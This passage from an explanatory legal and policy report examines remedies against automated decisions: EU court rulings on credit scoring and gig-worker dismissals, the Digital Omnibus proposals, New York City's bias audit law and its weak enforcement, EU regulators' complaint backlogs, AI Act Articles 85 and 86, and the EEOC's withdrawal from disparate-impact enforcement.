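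Later complainants can also rely on the ruling, but they may still have to wait. An Austrian court has since applied it to another credit agency. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that this case reached the court because the authority missed its six-month deadline for a decision.

### When a score is a decision

CK could pursue the credit agency partly because of a case someone else had brought. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman the courts call OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. In July 2018 she asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

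That October, OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. In June 2020 the authority declined to act, and she sued it in the Wiesbaden administrative court, which in October 2021 asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 applied to SCHUFA.

SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the lender made the decision. Under that argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask how the score worked, because the lender did not know and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as making the decision. On 7 December 2023 the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

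Carmen Arroyo lost to CoreLogic on almost the same question, though her landlord had chosen CrimSAFE's settings, whereas SCHUFA designed its own score. The European court also reasoned differently, asking what would happen to the person's rights if the law didn't cover the agency and reading "decision" broadly to protect those rights.

But "draws strongly" is another open-ended standard. OQ could meet it easily because the Wiesbaden court had found that lenders almost always refuse an applicant whose score is too low. It would be harder to prove that a lender draws strongly on the score if it also uses its own information and sometimes approves people with poor scores, and the records showing how often it does so are in its own files. A job applicant who used the ruling to challenge a recruitment software company would face the same uncertainty. She would have a good argument that the company's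 ranking is a decision, provided she could show that employers follow it.

The ruling did not give OQ a loan or any money, but it was very useful to other people because it binds courts throughout the EU and applies Article 22 to agencies that supply scores. SCHUFA later announced a new score based on twelve published criteria. The ruling was only one of several pressures on the company, which had faced political criticism for years.

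### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The drivers had more support than CK or OQ. The British App Drivers and Couriers Union backed them, as did Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers get their data. Its founder, James Farrar, is a former Uber driver who had already beaten the company in Britain's Supreme Court over employment rights. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, without going through a regulator.

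There were three cases. Two concerned access to the data that Uber and Ola held on drivers, including information on how the apps allocated rides. In the third, drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and locked out of the app wanted to know why.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court gave the drivers only part of what they wanted. It accepted Uber's account that staff had investigated the alleged fraud, so it found that Uber had not dismissed drivers solely by automated means. It did find one solely automated decision at Ola, where software docked drivers' earnings for rides it classified as invalid, and it ordered Ola to explain the main criteria.

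The drivers appealed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal largely agreed with them. It found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the dismissals, and it rejected the companies' claims that trade secrets prevented a proper explanation. The two courts had reached opposite conclusions on the same facts about whether the dismissals were "solely" automated, so the drivers needed two rounds of litigation. A single driver with no union would probably have stopped after the first.

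The appeal court also attached a penalty of €4,000 a day to its order, payable to the drivers, which the Austrian system had failed to do for CK. In October 2023 an Amsterdam judge found that Uber still hadn't given two of the drivers an adequate explanation and put the penalties at €584,000, or 146 days' worth. Uber had as much reason as Dun & Bradstreet to argue about what an adequate explanation was, but unlike Dun & Bradstreet it had to pay for the delay.

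The drivers sued for information rather than lost earnings, so they won explanations and the penalties but no back pay. Ordinary litigants can't count on such penalties, because a court that orders them expects the company to obey and so avoid paying them. The backers also wanted information that the drivers could not have obtained alone, about how the companies managed their whole workforce, to use in bargaining.

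### Who paid and who gained

| Litigant | Route and time | Who bore the cost | What the litigant gained | What others gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK | Complaint, then administrative courts; over three years from the Vienna court's question to the answer | CK for her own lawyer, the state for the authority and courts | A right to a proper explanation, with the details left to Vienna | A definition of "meaningful information" and review of claimed secrets, across the EU |
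| OQ | Complaint, then a suit against the regulator; five years and five months from her request to the EU ruling | OQ or her lawyer at first, with German courts normally making the loser pay | A ruling that Article 22 can apply to SCHUFA | The same protection against any agency whose score others rely on heavily |
| Uber and Ola drivers | Straight to court; about three years to the appeal ruling | The drivers and the organisations behind them, with Dutch courts awarding winners only modest fixed sums | Explanations, and penalties of €584,000 due from Uber | A persuasive precedent on token human review, binding nobody outside the Netherlands |

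In each case other people gained far more than the litigant did. A credit agency scores millions of people, so if the SCHUFA and CK rulings together saved one person in a thousand from a wrong refusal, they would justify spending several times what any of these claimants could have spent. The EU has these interpretations because a few people kept litigating when anyone relying on her own money would have been sensible to stop.

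Open-ended wording has also worked better than the individual legal bills suggest. When the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, legislators could hardly have written a precise duty that covered both SCHUFA's scoring and Uber's fraud checks. The word "decision" was broad enough for the court to keep a scoring agency from escaping the rule. A narrower word might have been cheaper to enforce but of no use to OQ.

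### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing several of these provisions (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its stated aim is to reduce the regulatory burden on people, businesses and administrations (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*).

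The Commission wanted to replace Article 22's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies may use them. It also wanted to settle the dispute over the word "necessary" by letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The new wording would be clearer and therefore cheaper to apply, but the clarity would help the company. An applicant would no longer have to pay a lawyer to argue that the decision was unnecessary because a human could have made it, but only because the law would rule out that argument. She would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

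The second change would make it easier for companies to refuse access requests or charge for them. The GDPR already lets a company do so if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the company has to prove that it is. The Commission proposed to extend this to requests in which people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. It also proposed to lower the burden of proof, so that a company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request is excessive.

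Companies complain, with reason, that some people send requests hoping for a late or incomplete answer so that they can claim compensation, and that some lawyers use requests to burden an opponent. But the proposal would also affect honest claimants. CK's request would probably still have been allowed, because she wanted to understand her assessment and correct it if it was wrong, which is what data protection is for. The Uber and Ola drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute, which the companies argued was an abuse even under the existing law. The Amsterdam judges disagreed. In October 2023 the Court of Justice likewise ruled that a dental patient could have her records free of charge even if she wanted them for a negligence claim.

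Under the Commission's version, a company could refuse such a request with a single letter, leaving the person to complain or sue. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the package would weaken workers' data protection rights.

The Commission also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data. Pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, would have fallen outside the GDPR for some companies that held it. A software company that scored applicants by code number, and left the employer to match codes to names, might then have argued that it held no personal data and did not have to explain its scores to applicants. That would have reopened the gap between lender and agency that the SCHUFA ruling closed.

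The EU's data protection regulators raised serious concerns about the GDPR changes in a joint opinion, as SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in February. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, circulated their first compromise the same month, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). It removed several of the changes that campaigners considered most dangerous, reportedly including the rewriting of Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still wanted the whole package rejected. From the other side, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June that the Council was about to deliver less reform than the Commission had proposed.

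The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the position would also let companies train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, subject to a right to object, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

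Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. In June, a joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions and people's data rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then proposed many amendments, and the campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and online privacy for its *Ranking*.

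Rudl expected Parliament's position in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. The Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that the talks have paused because of divisions inside the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group. Once Parliament has a position, it still has to negotiate a common text with the Council. Until both approve one, the GDPR's existing wording stays in force, and so do the rulings that CK and OQ obtained.

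## What did New York City's bias audit law do for job applicants?

CK and the Uber drivers spent years finding out what the GDPR's general wording required. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing on 5 July 2023, is more specific. It gives employers that use hiring software a short list of tasks with numbers and deadlines. But whether those tasks apply depends on one open-ended phrase, and the employer is the first to interpret it.

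### What employers must do

The law requires a yearly bias audit, and the department's rule sets out the details (listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*). The auditor must be independent, which excludes anyone who helped develop the tool or who has a job with or a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

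The employer must publish the ratios and the number of applicants on its website before using the tool, and keep them there until six months after it stops using the tool. Its advance notice to candidates who live in the city must also list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses.

The New York City Council set a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and any others on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later violation. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe between $182,000 and about $547,000. A missing notice is a separate violation, which could push the total much higher. Applicants receive none of this money, which goes to the city.

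The law sets no minimum impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of frequently asked questions, confirms that employers don't have to take any particular action after a bad result. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it risks a claim under older discrimination laws.

### Who decides whether the law applies

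The department spent until April 2023, about 17 months after the Council passed the law, turning the phrase "substantially assist or replace", which limits the law's scope, into something more definite. Under its rule, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Some invented employers show how the test works:

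| How the employer uses the score | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| The score alone decides who gets an interview | Yes |
| Score 40%, CV 30%, written test 30% | Yes |
| Score 40%, CV 40%, written test 20% | No, because the score only ties for the greatest weight |
| Recruiters read every CV and "take the score into account" | It depends on what the recruiters actually do |

The test is fairly clear as written, but an outsider can't apply it without knowing how much weight recruiters give the score, which many recruiters couldn't quantify themselves. Two employers can use the same software and have different duties, so a job seeker who applies to both might be able to read an audit from only one.

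The rule also leaves out some software that could harm applicants. It covers only techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses which details matter or how much they matter. A fixed age cut-off set by a person, like the one the EEOC alleged at iTutorGroup, would probably fall outside the law, and the required audit doesn't cover age or disability. The department also exempts tools that scan a bank of CVs or invite people to apply, because the people they assess haven't applied for a specific job, so the Workday feature that finds past applicants for recruiters would probably be exempt.

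### What an applicant can do

An applicant can look for the audit and the notice before she applies, and decide not to apply if she dislikes what she finds. The employer doesn't have to email her, because it can give notice through a general statement in the careers section of its website. Ten business days after posting the statement, the employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants for any job, including jobs it advertises later.

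The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available. Under the department's rule, employers don't have to provide an alternative, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this provision as a right to opt out. The applicant can also write to ask what type of data the tool uses, where the data came from and how long the employer keeps it, and the employer has 30 days to answer. The law doesn't entitle her to her score or to a reason for her rejection. CK's right to an explanation was vague and hard to enforce, but an explanation would be more useful than the information New York's law entitles applicants to.

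If an applicant thinks an employer has broken the law, she can complain for free through the department's website or the city's 311 phone line. The department asks for details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice she received and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know the tool's name, or even that the employer used one. Even if the department fines the employer, she won't get compensation or have her application reconsidered.

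The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection passes claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. An applicant can also still sue under existing law, and the published audit could help her do so. Carmen Arroyo's lawyers needed company records and an expert to show how CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening tool, treated Latino applicants. Local Law 144 requires the employer to pay for similar statistics about its hiring tool and put them online. For a claimant with little money, this could be the most valuable part of the law. But because the statistics could be used in a lawsuit, an employer with bad results has a strong reason not to publish them.

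### Looking for audits as a job seeker would

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for these documents in late 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They trained the students for an hour and assigned them employers from a random sample of 391. Most employers in the pool had recently hired Cornell graduates, and the others included popular providers of internships. The students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes. They didn't submit applications, so they couldn't find notices that employers sent only to applicants.

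The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice. At those rates, an applicant who looked into 50 employers could spend 25 hours and expect to find two or three audits. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for notices and 19 when looking for audits, and often mistook privacy notices or diversity reports for them.

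A low count doesn't show that employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be keeping an audit private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell which of the employers without a posted audit are breaking the law.

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to check the findings. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The replies show how easily an employer can answer a question about its audit by saying that it didn't need one. They can't show how many employers use covered tools, because few replied and those with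 something to hide had the least reason to.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that the students found, only nine were below the four-fifths guideline of 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the students started searching, though it may have done so only because it had stopped using the tool.

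Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise employers to break the publication rule because a discrimination suit could cost more than the city's penalties. If an unaudited employer had a one in a hundred chance of a fine in a given year, even a fine of about $547,000 would cost it only about $5,500 a year on average. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.7 could cost it much more, because any rejected applicant's lawyer could use that figure in a discrimination suit.

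### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities spent hundreds of hours on the work and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applications. This software doesn't always score or rank people, so the gap overstates the number of missing audits, perhaps by a lot.

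This larger collection looked worse than the students' sample. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The two results are closer than they seem, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low one is enough to count it in the 53%. Some low ratios would also occur by chance, especially in small groups.

The averages matter less to an applicant than whether she can trust the audit for the employer that rejected her. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Employers can't compel people to give this information, and the department doesn't let auditors infer it. The researchers calculated how much difference the missing people could make to one group's selection rate:

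selected ÷ (known + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (known + missing)

Here "known" is the number of applicants the employer recorded as members of the group, "selected" is the number of those the tool passed, and "missing" is the number of all applicants who left their race or sex blank. Suppose a tool passed 40 of 100 Black applicants and half of the white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, it would have passed 40 of 150 Black applicants, and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were Black and the tool passed them, the ratio would be 1.2.

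By this calculation, 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%. An applicant whose group has a published ratio of 0.9 might still have a claim, but to find out she would need the employer's records and an expert, an expense that publication was supposed to spare her.

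The median test can also hide disparities among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 75 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. The audit complies with the law but misses this disparity because the auditor measured a cut-off that the employer doesn't use.

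Some audits contain little information about the employer. About one in six reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in one case the auditor generated the scores with a random number function. The rule also lets employers pool their data with that of others using the same tool. The researchers found identical results in reports from different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, and thought the results likely came from the same analysis. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from a particular employer.

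These are failures of a precise rule. The department specified a calculation that anybody could repeat, but auditors could comply without measuring what happened to applicants. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can encourage box-ticking, and that warning applies here. A vaguer duty to test for bias properly might have caught the median problem, although somebody would have had to pay for a dispute over what "properly" meant.

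### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read policies, made test calls to 311 and repeated one of the department's compliance checks. They concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The department relied on complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology company's blog. Part of the reason was the phone line, which connected only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it was about. They also report that the department's website didn't explain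 how to complain about a hiring tool, and that the department had never looked into why it received so few complaints.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted its results. The department might have rejected these after a full investigation, but its staff had skipped their enforcement workbook and hadn't consulted the city's technology office, so they weren't in a strong position to find violations.

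The department took the list of companies it checked from the research at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. That list included only companies that had published something, so an employer that had ignored the law completely couldn't have appeared on it.

In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The lack of evidence means little, because outsiders can't distinguish an employer that breaks the law from one the law doesn't cover. The point about resources is fairer, since any agency with many laws to enforce would find it hard to justify assigning staff to one that produced a complaint a year.

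The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, technical help from the city's technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where needed. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had found, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, which left applicants to discover violations themselves.

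Wright and colleagues wrote that the department has no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading fits the text better, because the law authorises the city's lawyers to bring any action needed to correct a violation, without requiring a complaint first.

### A more aggressive department

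Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new research division to support data-heavy investigations. The firm advises clients to list their automated employment decision tools before the department contacts them. The Chief reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws (*As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, 2026).

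This could help applicants, but the department also has to deal with personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Those subjects will probably bring it more complaints and easier cases than hiring tools will, because a consumer can see a hidden fee on her bill.

The Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. In October the Council also held a hearing on a package of AI bills, some of which would let individuals sue. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that several bills would hold companies to standards that nobody had yet defined. He wanted clear, published standards before any enforcement. Applicants could also use such standards if they covered something applicants could observe.

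### Vague scope, missing information or weak enforcement?

The department's review of 32 companies comes closest to showing the effect of weak enforcement alone. All of them had published audits, so the department didn't have to search for hidden documents or prove that the law applied to a company that denied using a covered tool. It still found only one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. With better training and the workbook it already had, the department could probably have found many of the problems it missed, at little cost. But these companies had already done most of what the law requires, and applicants to other employers had far less information.

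It is harder to separate the effects of vague scope and missing information among employers that published nothing. Some of the 23 that said the law didn't apply to them were surely right. Others may have relied on the weighting test, which they couldn't have done under a sharper definition. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however much recruiters rely on it. An employer would then only have to say whether it used such a system. But employers would have to pay for audits of tools that hardly affect their decisions, and would lose an incentive to give software less weight.

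Even with that definition, an applicant wouldn't know which employers used scoring software. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish the audits in one place. An applicant could then search the register in a minute instead of searching each employer's website for half an hour. If she knew that an employer used a scoring tool and found no entry for it, she would have most of what she needed to file a complaint.

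Applicants probably suffered most from a lack of information, because someone who doesn't know that a tool assessed her can't complain, however precise the law is. The wording of the law's scope has mattered less since the 2023 rule. It would matter more if the department started questioning employers, because each one could then argue about how much weight it gave to a score. The department could have solved much of both problems by asking a hundred large employers what hiring software they used and how their recruiters used the results. That would have cost far less than a hundred applicants trying to find out separately, and it didn't require a new law.

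Even if every employer had complied, a rejected applicant would have received only a notice and a table of impact ratios. She could have filed a complaint for free, but it couldn't have gotten her an interview. The law may have helped applicants indirectly if other employers, like the one in the Cornell study, stopped using the tools in New York. Human recruiters now evaluate applicants to that company, and no one has to publish impact ratios for the recruiters' decisions.

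## Can a complaint to a regulator replace a lawsuit?

Complaining to a regulator is usually free, and the public pays for the investigators. Regulators can also demand evidence that a private claimant could get only by suing. European data protection authorities can order a company to hand over information and let inspectors into its offices, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can subpoena an employer's hiring records. Carmen Arroyo's complaint to a state agency got her family a flat within months, while her lawsuit against CoreLogic got her nothing.

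A regulator also has a stronger reason than any single applicant to find out what a vague term means, because it acts for everyone who would benefit from the answer.

A free complaint process helps only people who use it, and hardly anyone complained to New York City about hiring tools. European data protection authorities, by contrast, receive too many complaints.

### Fines and other results in Europe

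Only 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to *Data Protection Day* (2025) by the campaign group noyb, which calculated the figure from the authorities' statistics. The rate was highest in Slovakia, at 6.84%, and lowest in the Netherlands, at 0.03%.

These figures are a poor measure of whether complaining helped the person who complained. The Austrian authority upheld CK's complaint, while the authority in Hesse declined to act on OQ's. Neither complaint led to a fine at that stage, so they count the same in a fine rate.

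The rate has other faults. noyb counted investigations that authorities began themselves as well as complaints, and some of the complaints had no merit. One fine can also resolve many complaints about the same practice. According to the European Data Protection Board, through which the national authorities coordinate, Danish law doesn't let the regulator impose fines, and Slovenia's authority could not fine anyone under the GDPR until the country passed the necessary legislation in 2023. EDPB (2023) also lists the other measures available to authorities, including reprimands, bans and orders to answer a person's request. An order to answer a request helps someone in CK's position more than a fine, which goes to the state.

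The authorities look more active when all their corrective measures are counted, not just fines, but not active enough to reassure a complainant. Spain's authority received 15,128 complaints in 2022 and issued 378 fines, by noyb's count. It used its corrective powers in 774 decisions that year, about one for every 20 complaints. The Dutch authority, with the equivalent of about 174 full-time staff, used its powers in 17 decisions. Some other complainants will have got what they wanted because the company gave way before any decision.

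The table shows noyb's fine rates alongside the average time authorities reported to the EDPB for closing a complaint, for some of the countries with both figures.

| Country | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Average months to close a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 9 |
| Greece | 2.65% | 5.2 |
| Croatia | 2.54% | 5 |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 5.5 |
| Sweden | 0.25% | 2.4 |
| France | 0.10% | 6 |

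Sweden's authority was the quickest of these and rarely fined anyone, while Slovakia's was the slowest and fined most often. A quick closure could mean that the authority solved the problem or set the complaint aside, and the average doesn't show which.

Fines do matter to people who might be harmed later. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. noyb therefore objects when the Austrian data protection authority drops a case because the company complied after years of argument. A complainant who only wanted an explanation would have it by then, but the company would have learned that it could delay without being fined.

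### Three days a case

Twenty countries gave the European Data Protection Board their average time to close a complaint. It ranged from two months in Spain to 18 in Romania, and was more than eight months in half of the countries. These averages cover only closed complaints, so a four-year-old dispute isn't counted until it ends. They also mix simple cases, such as an unanswered email, with disputes over scoring models, which probably take much longer.

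Austria is not among the 20. Its data protection authority has six months by law to decide a complaint, but three years is not unusual even for an unlawful cookie banner, according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025). The authority handled 4,030 proceedings in 2023 and has about 60 staff. Even if all of them did only casework, each case would get a little over three working days. An official could confirm in that time that a company had ignored a request, but it would take far longer to work out whether an explanation of a credit score was "meaningful" and whether the parts the company withheld were trade secrets.

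The Austrian authority tried to limit its queue by accepting only two complaints a month from any one person. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this limit, ruling that people may complain as often as they like unless they are abusing the system. The ruling protects frequent complainants but does not shorten the wait.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 representatives of data protection authorities from all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. The 2024 study found that most authorities lacked money and staff and often had to put complaints ahead of other work, according to FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*. That is a serious loss for people who never learn that an algorithm rejected them, because they cannot complain and depend on investigations that authorities start themselves. FRA also found that many authorities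 struggle to regulate new technologies.

Officials have an interest in saying they need bigger budgets. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines, and noyb concludes that authorities lack political will more than money. Comparing budgets with fines is weaker evidence than it looks, because fines are a small part of what an authority does, and most authorities took on new duties over the same period. But noyb has some evidence for its view. It says its litigation produced €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that European authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023. Its two largest cases, both against Meta, led to fines only after the EDPB overruled the Irish regulator. Authorities can evidently act against the largest companies when a well-organised complainant keeps pressing them, but CK could not have done that alone on noyb's scale.

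From April 2027, new EU rules will generally give regulators 15 months to investigate complaints that cross national borders, with a possible extension for complex cases. The rules would not have helped CK, whose dispute was entirely Austrian.

A European whose complaint gets no result can take the authority to court, as OQ did, so the authority can't handle complaints however it likes. But while complaining is free, challenging the outcome means suing the regulator. She also can't insist on a particular penalty. In September 2024 the Court of Justice held, in another case from Hesse, that an authority need not fine a company for every breach it finds.

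### Articles 85 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives individuals two further tools, which the European Parliament added during negotiations. Wachter (2024) notes in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* that the European Commission's original draft had no complaint procedure. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe an organisation has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether AI systems comply. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them, and of the main elements of the decision.

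Article 86 closes one gap in the GDPR by covering decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so an employer can't avoid it merely by having a recruiter approve the result. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which leaves fully automated refusals to the GDPR. The decision must have had a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and she must believe that effect harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system's use must also be on the Act's high-risk list, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. Screening by private landlords is not on the list, so Arroyo would probably have had no claim to an explanation in Europe either.

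Under Article 86, the organisation that used the system, not its developer, owes the explanation. An employer that bought a ranking tool may know little about how it ranks people. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", which is another open-ended standard. Courts will probably borrow from the ruling in CK's case, but someone will have to bring the first dispute. Article 86 is also missing from the Act's list of breaches that carry large fines, so national law sets the penalty for ignoring it.

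Article 85 of the AI Act is weaker than the GDPR's complaint procedure. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act doesn't require it to decide each one or tell complainants how their cases are going. The Act also doesn't let complainants go to court if the authority fails to respond within three months. Wachter counts Article 99(10), which guarantees judicial remedies and due process, among the Act's individual rights. But that paragraph concerns the authority's power to fine, so it should be more useful to a company that has been fined than to a complainant whom the authority has ignored.

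People may also struggle to know what to complain about. Developers must examine their data for bias, but Wachter points out that the Act neither defines bias nor sets an acceptable level of it. For most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, developers assess their own compliance and don't publish the result. A complainant doesn't have to prove a breach, though. Authorities can demand the developer's documentation and, under strict conditions, the source code. A rejected applicant could get these only by suing, if at all.

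Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so a rejected applicant probably can't make much use of it before then. She can already complain about practices that the Act prohibits, such as software that infers workers' emotions, but an employer doesn't yet breach the postponed duties by using an untested CV screener.

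### The American withdrawal

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact. On 15 September the EEOC gave its field offices until the end of the month to close every charge based solely on disparate impact, according to National Law Review's *Final Impact?* (2025). Each worker would receive a letter giving permission to sue. They would have 90 days from receiving it to file a suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025).

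Leah Cross, who had delivered parcels for Amazon, filed a charge with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in May 2023. She alleged that strict delivery quotas left drivers no time to use a bathroom and that this harmed women more than men. In December 2024 the EEOC told her it was "very interested" in her case, according to The Nation (2025). It interviewed her in January 2025 and closed the charge on 29 September without deciding whether she was right.

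Cross sued the EEOC for abandoning an investigation that she said the law required. Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed the case in November 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, he held that the closure had not injured her in a way that a court could remedy, because she could still sue Amazon herself. But the right to sue is not an adequate replacement for an investigation for a worker who can't afford a lawsuit. An investigation would have collected Amazon's records at public expense, and if the EEOC had found reasonable cause, it would have had to try to negotiate a settlement.

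The federal government went further in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The office's opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid them. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the department had discriminated by doing so. The worry is real, but an employer can also respond to unequal results by looking for a test that predicts performance better.

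Under the opinion's reading of Title VII, employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and background checks and aptitude tests would count as job-related from the start. Claimants would face heavier burdens. They would have to show that the particular practice caused the disparity from the first stage of the case, before discovery gives them the employer's records. They would also have to identify an equally effective practice with less unequal results.

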